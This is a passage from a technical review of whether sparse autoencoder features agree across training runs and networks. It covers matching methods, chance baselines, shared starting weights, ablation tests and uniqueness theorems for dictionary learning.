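Several latents often match the same partner. Lan and colleagues removed these many-to-one pairs for their main results. This raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35 on one pair of layers in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, but made little difference for most layers. They also removed latents that fire most strongly on punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose top five tokens had no word in common. The scores therefore describe only the pairs that passed these filters, typically about 20%. Split features are likely to be missing from them. For example, if a comma latent and a full-stop latent both match one punctuation latent, both pairs are removed.

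Within that fifth, the scores are far above chance. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs. RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. They also scored groups of latents that fire on related words:

| Networks and group | Pairs | SVCCA | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-70m and 160m, emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
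| Pythia-70m and 160m, time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, time | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, countries | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

Only the last of these could plausibly be chance, with a p-value of 0.07.

The shuffled scores also suggest that SVCCA probably compared only a single leading direction in each space. Two unrelated lists of $n$ numbers have an average absolute correlation of about $0.8/\sqrt n$, which is 0.16 for 24 numbers, 0.05 for 228 and 0.17 for 21. These values nearly match the shuffled scores in the table. If SVCCA had averaged over even two directions in each space, the shuffled scores would be about 50% higher, because CCA picks the combinations that correlate best. Using a single direction would help explain why RSA, which uses every coordinate, gives much lower scores, and why removing some pairs can change the SVCCA score so much.

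As another control, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs from Pythia-70m with SAEs from a randomly weighted copy. Only 1% of pairs remained after filtering, and they scored very low. The similarity between trained networks must therefore come from something they learned. But the scores also depend heavily on the SAEs, so a low score between two networks can be caused by the SAEs rather than the networks. Two SAEs trained on Pythia-70m with different seeds averaged only 0.376 at matching layers, well below the 0.70 for two different Gemma models. Lan and colleagues attribute this to short training, since these SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens and the public ones they used elsewhere on about 8 billion. Two SAEs trained with different seeds on a tiny one-layer story model scored 0.94.

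### Agreement hidden by superposition

Comparing neurons directly avoids any disagreement that SAEs add, but Longon and colleagues argue that superposition makes neurons look less similar than the features behind them. Suppose two networks represent the same independent features, but one has neurons that mix features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other mixes 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. The best-matched neurons share one feature out of two, so their correlation is 0.5. If one network gives each feature its own neuron and the other mixes $n$ features equally in each neuron, the highest correlation between their neurons is $1/\sqrt n$.

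This loss is provably recoverable if few enough features are active at once, the mixing is well behaved, and the method for undoing it is exact. Both networks then yield the same features up to order and sign, and one-to-one matching gives a score of 1.

To test this, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks to represent 64 known features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons, then trained TopK SAEs with 64 latents on each network. Even for features that both networks in a pair represented, almost every neuron's best match had a correlation below 0.5. Comparing latents instead of neurons raised the soft-matching score considerably for networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It lowered the score for those with 8, perhaps because each could represent only a few features and the two networks in the pair represented different ones. Longon and colleagues also ran the comparison with untrained SAEs to check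 that extra dimensions and sparsity alone did not produce the gain.

They report similar gains in the deep layers of image classifiers trained from different seeds. Linear regression predicts each unit from all the units in the other network, and its scores rose only when it used one network's latents to predict the other's neurons.

In the toy networks, each SAE had exactly one latent per feature. Real SAEs don't have this one-to-one match, and two runs on the same network can share fewer than half of their latents. The latent-to-latent score between two networks therefore reflects both this variation between runs and any real difference between the networks. Comparing two SAEs trained with different seeds on each network would give a rough idea of how high the score between networks could be.

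### Aligning with one rotation

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, aligned the coordinates instead. EleutherAI has published nine copies of Pythia-70m that differ in their training seed. McCann trained an SAE on one copy and applied it to the activations of the others. The average explained variance ranged from 0.75 at the best layer to −2.11 at the worst. A negative value means the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the average activation vector.

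McCann then ran both networks on the same text and found the rotation that brings the second network's activations closest to the first's, which is the same minimization as in Procrustes distance. After this rotation, the original SAE explained 0.85 to 0.99 of the variance without retraining. On a two-layer toy network trained to match brackets, explained variance rose from below zero to between 0.976 and 0.990.

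This shows that a rotation captures most of the difference in coordinates, but it is weaker evidence that the features are the same. In a control on the toy network, McCann gave the SAE random Gaussian vectors with the same average and covariance as the real activations, and the SAE explained 0.94 to 0.98 of their variance. An SAE that reconstructs noise this well would probably do well on any activations once a rotation had lined up their main directions.

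A more direct test is whether each latent fires on the same tokens in both networks. The average correlation between a latent's activations on the two Pythia networks was at most 0.075 without the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 with it, depending on the layer. With the rotation, between 15% and 51% of latents had a correlation above 0.5. So the rotation makes many latents transferable, but at most layers the majority still fire quite differently.

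McCann also reports that when each Pythia network had its own SAE, latents at intermediate layers had an average best decoder cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 with those of another network, with no rotation applied. This is hard to reconcile with the other results. McCann explains it by saying that the decoders align while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But a decoder has to write in the coordinates of the network whose activations it reconstructs. If one network's coordinates are a random rotation of the other's, the decoder directions should be rotated too, and the best cosines should be near 0.16.

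The cosines could be high because all the SAEs started from the same random directions and training barely moved them. McCann trained the Pythia SAEs on only 256 sequences of 256 tokens, about 65,000 tokens in total, and *Feature Lottery?* found an average cosine of 0.895 between a trained SAE and its own starting point. McCann's paper doesn't state how the SAEs' starting weights were set, so it's unclear whether they were shared. Comparing each trained SAE with its own starting weights would probably show whether this explanation is right.

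McCann makes the stronger claim that the rotations are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. One piece of evidence is their distance from the identity matrix, which averages 31.99, where random rotations in 512 dimensions give $\sqrt{2\cdot512}=32$. But since

$$\|R-I\|_F^2=2d-2\operatorname{tr}R ,$$

this shows only that the diagonal entries of $R$ sum to nearly zero. The eigenvalues also have the distribution expected of random rotations. A matrix that simply moved every coordinate one place along would pass both tests, although McCann separately rules out reorderings like that one. A harder problem is that activations vary very little in some directions. The data barely constrain the fitted rotation there, so that part of it could look random whatever the networks had learned.

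In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the same work, McCann says that a pair of large models for which the rotation doesn't improve reconstruction would refute the rotation account. This test is lenient, because a rotation fitted to align two sets of activations will nearly always help. McCann also recommends rotating steering vectors before using them on another network, but tested only unrotated vectors, which transferred badly.

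### Training one dictionary on both networks

Researchers can avoid matching altogether by training a single dictionary on both networks. A crosscoder reads the activation vectors of networks A and B together and gives each latent one shared activation $z_j$, but two decoder directions:

$$\hat x^A=b^A+\sum_j z_j\,d_j^A,\qquad \hat x^B=b^B+\sum_j z_j\,d_j^B .$$

Latent $j$ is by construction the same latent in both networks, but its two directions need not share coordinates. Each direction can have any length, so a latent that matters only in B should end up with $d_j^A$ near zero. Researchers use this to find what changes when a base model is fine-tuned into a chat model.

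Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that the usual training objective can produce such differences by itself. It adds the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_j z_j\bigl(\|d_j^A\|+\|d_j^B\|\bigr).$$

Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 in the chat model but only length $r$ in the base model, and the latent fires with strength 1. As with activations in an ordinary L1 SAE, the penalty shrinks the base direction by $\lambda/2$, to a length of $r-\lambda/2$. When $r$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best length is zero, and the concept appears to be missing from the base model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

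The other fault, latent decoupling, can affect concepts that are equally strong in both models. When one shared latent with two directions of length 1 fires with strength 1, the penalty is $\lambda(1+1)$. Using a separate latent for each model gives the same total penalty, $\lambda+\lambda$, and reconstructs just as well, so one shared concept can show up as two differences. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which each latent was apparently exclusive to one model and the two directions had a cosine of 1.

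They tested for both faults in the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. For each latent that looked exclusive to the chat model, they scaled its contribution to that model to best fit the base model's activations. If the latent is truly exclusive, the scaling factor should be close to zero relative to the one that best fits the chat model's activations. Many of the 3,176 apparently exclusive latents in the L1 crosscoder failed this test, but hardly any did in a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same average number of active latents. BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, and two active latents take up twice as much of its limit on active latents as one. The test relies on the two models sharing coordinates, which is a reasonable assumption after fine-tuning but not for networks trained separately.

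Universal SAEs, which Thasarathan and colleagues proposed in 2025, give each network its own encoder and decoder. The latent activations computed from one network have to reconstruct the activations of every network. A feature that only one network has can't help reconstruct the others' activations, so this objective favours shared features and could hide real differences between networks.

Giving both sides a single decoder causes a different problem, because the same concept can have a different direction on each side. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, using models that map images and captions into one space. They trained separate SAEs on images and captions, then identified the latents for 65 kinds of object. The image and text directions for the same object had an average cosine of only 0.49. Image latents matched those of another image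 SAE more closely than they matched text latents, so differences between runs don't fully explain the gap.

Lee and colleagues consider a single SAE trained on both kinds of input. They prove that, when very few concepts are active at once and the dictionary is large enough, separate latents for the two directions give a lower reconstruction loss. The same concept then looks like two features. With too few latents, merging some directions gives a lower loss. A latent halfway between two directions with a cosine of 0.49 misses about a quarter of the squared length of each, and its activations don't show that it stands for two directions. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend training a separate SAE for each kind of input and matching the latents afterwards.

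## Checking a claimed match: chance baselines and ablation

Two dictionaries that share no features can still look similar, because each latent has thousands of candidate partners and a few will be fairly close by chance. Even two latents that are much more similar than chance would explain can have different effects in the network. Checking a claimed match therefore requires a null baseline, which is the score two runs would get if they had learned nothing in common, and an ablation test, which removes each latent and compares the effects.

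### How close random directions get

Take one decoder direction in $d$ dimensions. Its squared cosines with $d$ perpendicular axes sum to 1, so its average squared cosine with a random direction is $1/d$. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small or Pythia-160M, a typical cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{768}\approx0.04$. Larger cosines are rare, since the probability of exceeding $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $m$ random directions, the best cosine should be near the value of $t$ at which $m\,e^{-dt^2/2}=1$, which is

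$$t\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}} .$$

For 32,768 latents in 768 dimensions, this gives 0.16. The formula runs slightly high, and a more exact calculation gives 0.15. The number of dimensions matters much more than the width. Doubling the dictionary adds less than 0.01, while halving the dimensions raises the best cosine to about 0.21. The table gives the average best cosine for a few sizes:

| Dimensions | 4,096 latents | 32,768 latents | 131,072 latents |
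|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 128 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 768 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the corresponding law for the closest pair in a set of random directions. With 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions, that pair would typically have a cosine of about 0.21. Even a single match at 0.7 is therefore very unlikely to be luck in a space this large, since finding one by chance would take more than $10^{100}$ random directions. In 10 dimensions, about 120 would be enough.

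The baseline matters more for averages and for weak matches. In the large Pythia test by Paulo and Belrose, pairs whose encoder and decoder matchings disagreed had an average cosine of 0.33, about twice the 0.15 expected by chance. Those latents may still share something learned, but chance could produce the same average if the directions were concentrated in about 150 of the 768 dimensions.

Directions can also be similar because activation vectors have a large mean. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, clustered activation vectors from Pythia-160M and found an average cosine of 0.36 between cluster centres, which fell to 0.002 when they subtracted the overall mean. For the image model DINOv2, it fell from 0.30 to about zero. If decoder directions stay close to uncentred data, they will have high cosines with each other whatever they represent, and a baseline computed from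 random directions will be too low.

A shuffled baseline can also be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* studies networks that solve physics equations and compares latents with quantities such as the steepness of the solution. Shuffling a quantity across positions destroys its smoothness, so every smooth quantity easily beat its shuffled version. The paper instead uses untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as baselines, since these also produce smooth patterns. Gerasimov and colleagues used a random-weight GPT-2 for a similar purpose.

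### Good reconstruction at chance-level agreement

An ICML 2026 workshop paper, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, reports every stability score next to its random baseline. In short training runs on stored activations, reconstruction could look converged while the similarity of decoder directions across seeds was within 1.5% of the baseline (at most about 0.152 if the baseline were 0.15). Longer training raised the agreement between directions, but agreement in activations and effects lagged behind.

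The paper (listed at a second workshop as *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*) also treats scores from different seed pairs as dependent. Five runs give ten pairs, and each run is in four of them, so one unusual run can distort 40% of the scores.

Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tracked both measures while training on a small transformer with 128 dimensions. Reconstruction error stopped improving within 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The mean maximum cosine between TopK runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73. Liu's formula for the random baseline, which is also based on the largest of many random cosines, matched simulated values to within 0.03%.

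Liu reports a cosine similarity of 0.73 as 2.44 times random, which puts the baseline at about 0.30. Such ratios are hard to compare across networks because their maximum depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.30, even identical dictionaries could reach only 3.3 times random. On one layer of Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, Liu's runs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times random. But the baseline for the widths in that experiment is at most about 0.12, so the cosine similarity was at most about 0.57, which is lower than 0.73 despite the larger ratio. Subtracting the baseline and dividing by one minus the baseline avoids this problem, and turns 0.73 into $(0.73-0.30)/(1-0.30)\approx0.61$.

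Beating the baseline is also not enough if something other than the data made the runs more alike. When Liu restarted dead latents during training, the mean maximum cosine jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below its level in runs without restarts. The jump may have happened because common restart methods point dead latents at badly reconstructed inputs, and two SAEs early in training may reconstruct the same inputs badly.

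Two runs can both score well on other quality tests without sharing features, so those scores can't replace a direct comparison. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for finding concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens were about as good at isolating a known concept in one latent as SAEs trained on 500 million, even where almost none of their latents matched.

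### Shared starting weights

Random baselines assume that the two runs started from unrelated weights. If they started from the same weights, as McCann's Pythia SAEs may have done, some of the initial agreement can survive training. If each run's version of a latent ends with a cosine of $q$ to the shared starting direction, and the two drift in unrelated ways, the cosine between them is about $q^2$. *Feature Lottery?* reports an average $q$ of 0.895, which gives $0.895^2\approx0.80$. That would pass a cutoff of 0.7 even if the runs had learned nothing in common.

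Gemma Scope is a widely used public set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose report that, according to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, all of these SAEs started from the same random seed. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matched Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think its positive results probably depend on that shared seed. The matches could still be real, but high cosine similarity between decoder vectors is weaker evidence of a match in Gemma Scope SAEs than in independent runs.

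Brzozowski and Chung measured how much a shared starting point can contribute to a match in archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a more stable design. Each decoder direction in these SAEs must stay close to a weighted average of cluster centres from the data. The published code starts every run's directions at the same cluster centres, so the runs are identical before training.

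To separate the design from the start, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting directions. The table shows one minus the average matched cosine between two runs, so lower means more similar:

| SAE | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

With the shared start, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed better. In a separate experiment on Pythia-160M, the runs of each design started from different random directions. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a direction in one run to the nearest direction in the other was about 0.17 for the ordinary SAE and 0.35 for the archetypal one. The experiments cover one layer of one language model and images from a single class (rabbits), with no search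 over settings, so archetypal SAEs might do better under other conditions. But the reported stability is not evidence for the archetypal design when the runs share a start.

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilization, where they start apart and move together. Only stabilization is evidence that the data led both runs to the same features. Tracking similarity from the first step shows which occurred. If the runs start independently, their similarity should begin near the random baseline and rise.

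### Removing a latent and its match

Li tested whether matched latents have the same effect on the network. The tests used two twelve-layer networks, DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and SigLIP, which learns from images with captions. For each of three combinations of network, layer and dictionary width, Li trained five ReLU SAEs from independent seeds, all with an L1 penalty.

From each SAE, Li sampled 128 latents and found their partners in the other four SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm on decoder cosines. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li removed each latent in turn from every patch, as for causal similarity. If $e_j$ and $e_k$ are the resulting changes in the output, the output error is

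$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|e_k-e_j\|^2}{\sum\|e_j\|^2},$$

summed over 500 images that Li had not used to train the SAEs. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change.

This is stricter than requiring a high causal similarity, because the size of each change counts as well as its direction. Two changes of equal size need a causal similarity of at least 0.875 to pass. The test is also asymmetric. If the partner's effect is in the same direction but half as strong, the error is exactly 0.25 and the pair passes. If the roles are reversed, the partner's effect is twice as strong, so the error is 1 and the pair fails.

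The results varied widely between settings. Here a strong match is one where the decoder cosine and the encoder cosine are both above 0.7:

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Latents per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Average active latents | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Strong matches | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |

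Only strong matches passed, but the share of strong matches that failed ranged from 11% at DINOv2 layer 11 to 41% at layer 6. So a count like Paulo and Belrose's, which also requires both cosines to reach 0.7, can overstate how many latents have the same effect in another run. The settings differ in several ways, so it's unclear whether depth, width or the number of active latents causes the failure rate to vary.

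The choice of 0.25 as the bound affects the pass rate less than the setting does. With a bound of 0.1, the pass rates were 7.5%, 34% and 61%, and with a bound of 0.5 they were 16%, 46% and 75%. On 500 new images, the number of passing pairs changed by at most 12 in any setting.

Li's control pairs almost never passed. When the second SAE had frozen random decoder directions, none of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed. Li also trained SAEs on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, which allows for crowded directions. In the two settings with this control, one pair in 5,120 passed. Li then gave each latent the partner of another latent from the same run, and none of these 1,536 pairs per setting passed. This last control is weak, because a partner chosen this way usually has nothing to do with the latent. Testing each latent's second-closest candidate would better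 show how precise the matching has to be.

Another check shows that decoder direction alone can be misleading. Li copied each SAE and moved the copy's encoder rows to different latents while leaving the decoder directions in place. Every latent then had a partner with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs per setting passed.

The passes were also concentrated in the same latents. At DINOv2 layer 6, 50 of the 640 sampled latents (8%) passed with their partners in all four other SAEs. If each pair had passed independently with a probability of 12%, about one latent in 5,000 would have passed with all four. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that most latents recur either nearly always or hardly ever.

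Li also tried to check whether latents that pass the test keep their meaning, by naming them after the labelled objects they fire on. But at most 65 of the 640 latents in any setting fired mainly on one kind of object, which was too few for a comparison. Passing the test therefore shows that latents have a similar effect on the output, but not that they share an interpretation.

### Predicting the effect from the layer

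Like causal similarity, the output test takes a lot of compute, so Li also compared what the two latents add at the layer itself. On one patch, latent $j$ adds $z_jd_j$ and its partner adds $z_kd_k$. The squared distance between these vectors is $z_j^2+z_k^2-2z_jz_k(d_j\cdot d_k)$. Averaging over patches and dividing by the first latent's energy gives the layer error,

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho .$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the activation cosine, and $r=\sqrt{\mathbb E[z_k^2]/\mathbb E[z_j^2]}$ is the partner's overall strength relative to the first latent's. The error is zero only if all three equal 1. For given cosines, it is lowest at $r=c\rho$, where it equals $1-c^2\rho^2$, so an error below 0.25 requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. If both cosines are 0.7, the usual cutoff, the error is at least 0.76, far above 0.25.

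Predicting that a pair would pass the output test whenever its layer error was at most 0.25 was wrong for 34, 23 and 34 of the 2,560 pairs in the three settings. A rule based on decoder and encoder cosines, with cutoffs of 0.96 and 0.71 that Li had fitted in a separate setting, was wrong for 57, 66 and 86. Li introduced the layer error after seeing the main results, but it also beat the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of latents. The output test gave inconsistent results about as often as the layer error rule was wrong, with 28 to 46 pairs per setting passing on one half of the images and failing on the other.

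This prediction depends mostly on activations. When Li set $c$ to 1 and refitted the cutoff, the rule was wrong for 33, 54 and 37 pairs on the new images, compared with 42, 27 and 28 for the full formula. That makes sense because the Hungarian algorithm had already chosen these pairs for their similar directions. Direction may still be important for arbitrary pairs.

The later layers can still amplify a small difference. One pair at DINOv2 layer 11 had a layer error of 0.18 and an output error of 0.45, and this mismatch persisted on a third set of images. The two effects were almost equal in size, so they must have differed mainly in direction. At DINOv2 layer 6, the layer error took about 0.01 seconds per pair and the output test about 1.1 seconds, so it is practical to screen all pairs with the layer error and run the output test where the final effect matters.

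### Replacing one latent with several

A latent can fail the test with its partner because the other run has split it into several latents. Li checked for this by replacing the partner with a group, built in two ways. Greedy selection added latents one at a time, up to eight, each at full strength, choosing whichever brought the group's contribution closest to the original latent's. Ridge regression fitted a weight to every latent in the other run, with a small penalty on large weights. Li then removed the group's combined contribution and applied the same output test. The stitching experiments of Leask and colleagues instead scored swaps by reconstruction.

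SPLIT shows what this test can detect. For the punctuation latent and the comma latent, $c=0.94$ and $r=\rho=0.71$, so the layer error is $1+0.5-0.94=0.56$ and the match fails. When the full-stop latent is added, the group removes a direction 20 degrees from $u$ on every punctuation mark. The error falls to $2-2\cos20^\circ=0.12$, and the match passes.

If clean splits like this one were common in Li's SAEs, groups should have rescued many failed pairs. They rescued very few:

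| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass with single partner | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Pass with greedy group | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Pass with ridge regression | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |
| Weak matches | 2,048 | 1,222 | 544 |
| Weak matches that pass with greedy group | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Weak matches that pass with ridge regression | 2 | 4 | 11 |

Most of the gain from ridge regression came from strong matches, where adjusting the partner's strength may have been enough. For 86% to 95% of the weak matches, greedy selection found no latent worth adding. In a clean split, however, adding even one narrow latent reduces the error if its direction is within 60 degrees of the broad latent's. So it is unlikely that most of the weak matches in these SAEs are broad latents that the other run split.

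But this rules out less than it seems to. Applying the layer error to one or two latents of run A in each small case shows which relations a group can recover. A value of 1 is what removing nothing would score. For ROTATION, the calculation allows signed activations and assumes that run A's four latents vary independently and equally:

| Latent in run A | Single partner | Best group at full strength | Best weighted group |
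|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SPLIT, "punctuation" | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| COMPOSITION, "blue" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ABSORPTION, "starts with L" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| ABSORPTION, "lion" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ROTATION, $e_1$ | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Only SPLIT changes from a fail to a pass. In COMPOSITION, run B's three blue latents fire on exactly the right inputs, but removing them also removes the circle, square or triangle. No set of weights can fix this, because each latent carries colour and shape in one direction. ROTATION fails for a similar reason. Li's low rescue counts are therefore compatible with many composite or rotated latents. In ABSORPTION, the "starts with L" latent passes with its single partner, so a bound of 0.25 also misses a gap covering 20% of a latent's energy.

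Even for SPLIT, the test works only when it starts from the broad latent and matches it to the narrow ones. If it starts from the comma latent, the punctuation partner has an error of 1.12, and the best weight reduces this only to 0.56, because run A has no latent that fires only on commas. In an even two-way split, two of the three latents are narrow, so a sample of latents from both runs would contain more failures that no group of latents can fix than failures that a group can fix.

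Li's results also come from image models, L1-trained SAEs and pairs of equal width. For the three main settings, Li reports the group replacements only at the 0.25 bound. In a fourth setting, which Li used to develop the test, changing the bound to 0.1 or 0.5 made little difference. The type of SAE and the widths could matter more, because TopK SAEs vary more between seeds in most studies and splitting is best known from comparisons between narrow and wide dictionaries.

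## Whether disagreement means there is no true set of features

Two runs on the same network often share fewer than half of their latents. Some researchers take this as evidence that the network has no fixed list of features to find. The argument goes like this:

1. The network has one true set of features.
2. Every successful SAE run finds that set.
3. Two runs should therefore have the same latents, apart from order and scale.
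4. They don't.

If SAE runs disagree, either there is no true set of features or SAE runs don't find it. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show which is true, and most of the dispute is about that question.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the latents of an SAE trained on a full dataset and one trained on a random part of it converge under four conditions. Both runs must minimize the same loss, and their samples must represent the same population of activations. Training must come close to the lowest possible loss, and every SAE with that lowest loss must have the same latents, a property called identifiability. The reasoning also covers two seeds. If they are trained on the same data with the same loss, they meet the first two conditions, so their disagreement must come from training that doesn't come close enough to the lowest loss or from a lack of identifiability.

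Whether SAE runs agree does not settle whether the network has a true set of features. In COMPOSITION, an L1 penalty favours nine latents that each combine a colour with a shape, even if the network represents colour and shape separately. Every run could then find the same nine latents and be wrong about the network. A network could also have a true set of features that no SAE loss singles out.

### What each side claims

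Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They argue that no dictionary width gives a set with all three properties, since stitching shows that narrow SAEs miss features and meta-SAEs show that latents in wide SAEs break down into smaller ones. But they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several widths and using whichever suits the task.

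Paulo and Belrose recommend treating SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than an inventory of what the model uses. In their view, researchers divide activation space into categories that they can always divide further. However, they attribute the disagreement between runs to training, because the SAE loss has many local optima. Runs that get stuck in different optima will disagree whether or not the network has a true set of features.

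Song and colleagues reply that stable parts make a useful decomposition more useful. They accept that exploratory work can rely on a single run, but want researchers who make claims about causes or safety to measure and report how stable their features are. They also argue that a circuit built from unstable features is hard to validate, in response to the suggestion that circuits matter more than individual features.

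In the conference version of their paper, Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity when they design, benchmark or share SAEs, and find that two or three runs are usually enough to estimate it. They say someone with a single applied question may do better to use the compute for longer training and list the lack of a consistency check as a limitation. This case for reporting consistency doesn't depend on a true set of features existing, so Paulo and Belrose could accept most of it.

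### When a dictionary is unique

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can write any vector in infinitely many ways, but sparsity can remove that freedom. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) suppose that every data vector is $y=Aa$, where the columns of $A$ are $m$ true directions and at most $k$ entries of $a$ are nonzero. Order and scale remain free, as in an SAE, but everything else is fixed if two conditions hold. The first, called the spark condition, is that two different $k$-sparse lists never produce the same vector:

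$$Aa=Aa' \;\Rightarrow\; a=a' .$$

One condition is that any $2k$ of the directions are linearly independent. The other is that the data cover every combination of $k$ active directions. There are $\binom mk$ such combinations, and $k+1$ random examples of each are enough. Any other dictionary of $m$ directions that reproduces the data with $k$-sparse activations is then the same one, up to order and scale.

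The idea behind the proof is that inputs using the same $k$ directions fill a $k$-dimensional subspace, which the other dictionary must also span with $k$ of its directions. When $k = 2$, for example, the plane of "blue" and "square" meets the plane of "blue" and "circle" only along "blue", so the other dictionary needs a direction there too.

COMPOSITION shows what goes wrong without coverage. Run A's six directions satisfy the spark condition for $k=2$, but the inputs contain only nine of the 15 possible pairs, always at strength 1. We can therefore add any vector $v$ to all three colour directions and subtract it from all three shape directions without changing any input:

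$$(d_{\text{blue}}+v)+(d_{\text{square}}-v)=d_{\text{blue}}+d_{\text{square}} .$$

Infinitely many six-latent dictionaries fit these data perfectly, and an L1 penalty doesn't pick the right one. If $v$ is the sum of the shape directions minus the sum of the colour directions, divided by six, then subtracting $v$ from each shape direction and adding it to each colour direction gives another dictionary that fits perfectly. With its directions rescaled to unit length, the total activation per input falls from 2 to 1.83, so its L1 penalty is lower than that of the right dictionary.

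Training data can't cover every combination of active latents in a real dictionary. With 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, there are about $10^{180}$ combinations, while SAEs typically train on fewer than $10^{11}$ tokens. Hillar and Sommer's theorem therefore doesn't establish that a real dictionary is unique, but it could still be unique because their sample sizes are sufficient, not necessary.

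Song and colleagues apply the theorem to TopK SAEs, which allow at most $k$ active latents. They also require near-zero reconstruction error on data that cover the combinations, and an encoder $E$ that undoes the decoder, so that $E(Af)=f$ for every $k$-sparse list $f$. The encoder requirement implies the spark condition, because if $Af=Af'$ for two $k$-sparse lists, then $f=E(Af)=E(Af')=f'$.

Researchers can measure the reconstruction error and test the encoder, but they can't check coverage without knowing the true features. Song and colleagues therefore treat their language-model results as evidence of approximate consistency, not as a guarantee. The reconstruction requirement also seems far from met, since the main TopK SAEs in the 96-seed study leave 11% of the variance unexplained.

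The theorem also assumes that the SAE has the right width and $k$. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg) relaxes this. It assumes that activation vectors are exact sums of at most $K$ out of $M$ true directions, that every combination occurs at richly varied strengths, and that a stronger version of the spark condition holds for every dictionary being compared. Under these conditions, no dictionary of any size can describe the vectors with fewer than $K$ active latents, and a dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions needs at least $2K$ active latents on some inputs.

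COMPOSITION is an apparent counterexample only because colours never mix and strengths never vary, which lets run B use one active latent where run A uses two. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied independently, a single "blue square" direction could not reproduce every blue square.

### How real activations break the conditions

Coverage fails when features are correlated. If two features always occur together, nothing in the activations can separate them. If they only rarely occur apart, many dictionaries perform almost equally well, and the random seed may determine which one a run learns.

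Hierarchy creates a more specific ambiguity. Let $z_g$ and $z_s$ be the activations of "starts with L" and "lion", with directions $g$ and $s$. Adapting an identity from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*,

$$z_g\,g+z_s\,s=(z_g+\lambda z_s)\,g+z_s\,(s-\lambda g).$$

The right-hand side is a different pair of latents with the same reconstruction. For any $\lambda$ that keeps the activations nonnegative, it uses no more active latents than the left-hand side. Setting $\lambda=-1$ gives run B in ABSORPTION.

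Peng and colleagues rule out negative values of $\lambda$ by assuming that the general feature is sometimes very weak where the specific one is strong. Without that assumption, their theory would allow absorption. Positive values are still possible, and they change the directions but not when the latents fire. The "lion" directions at $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=2$ have a cosine similarity of only 0.45. An L1 penalty would be lower at the smaller value, but a TopK loss would be the same at both. Two TopK runs could therefore have "lion" latents that fire on the same inputs but whose decoder directions fall below a cosine cutoff of 0.7.

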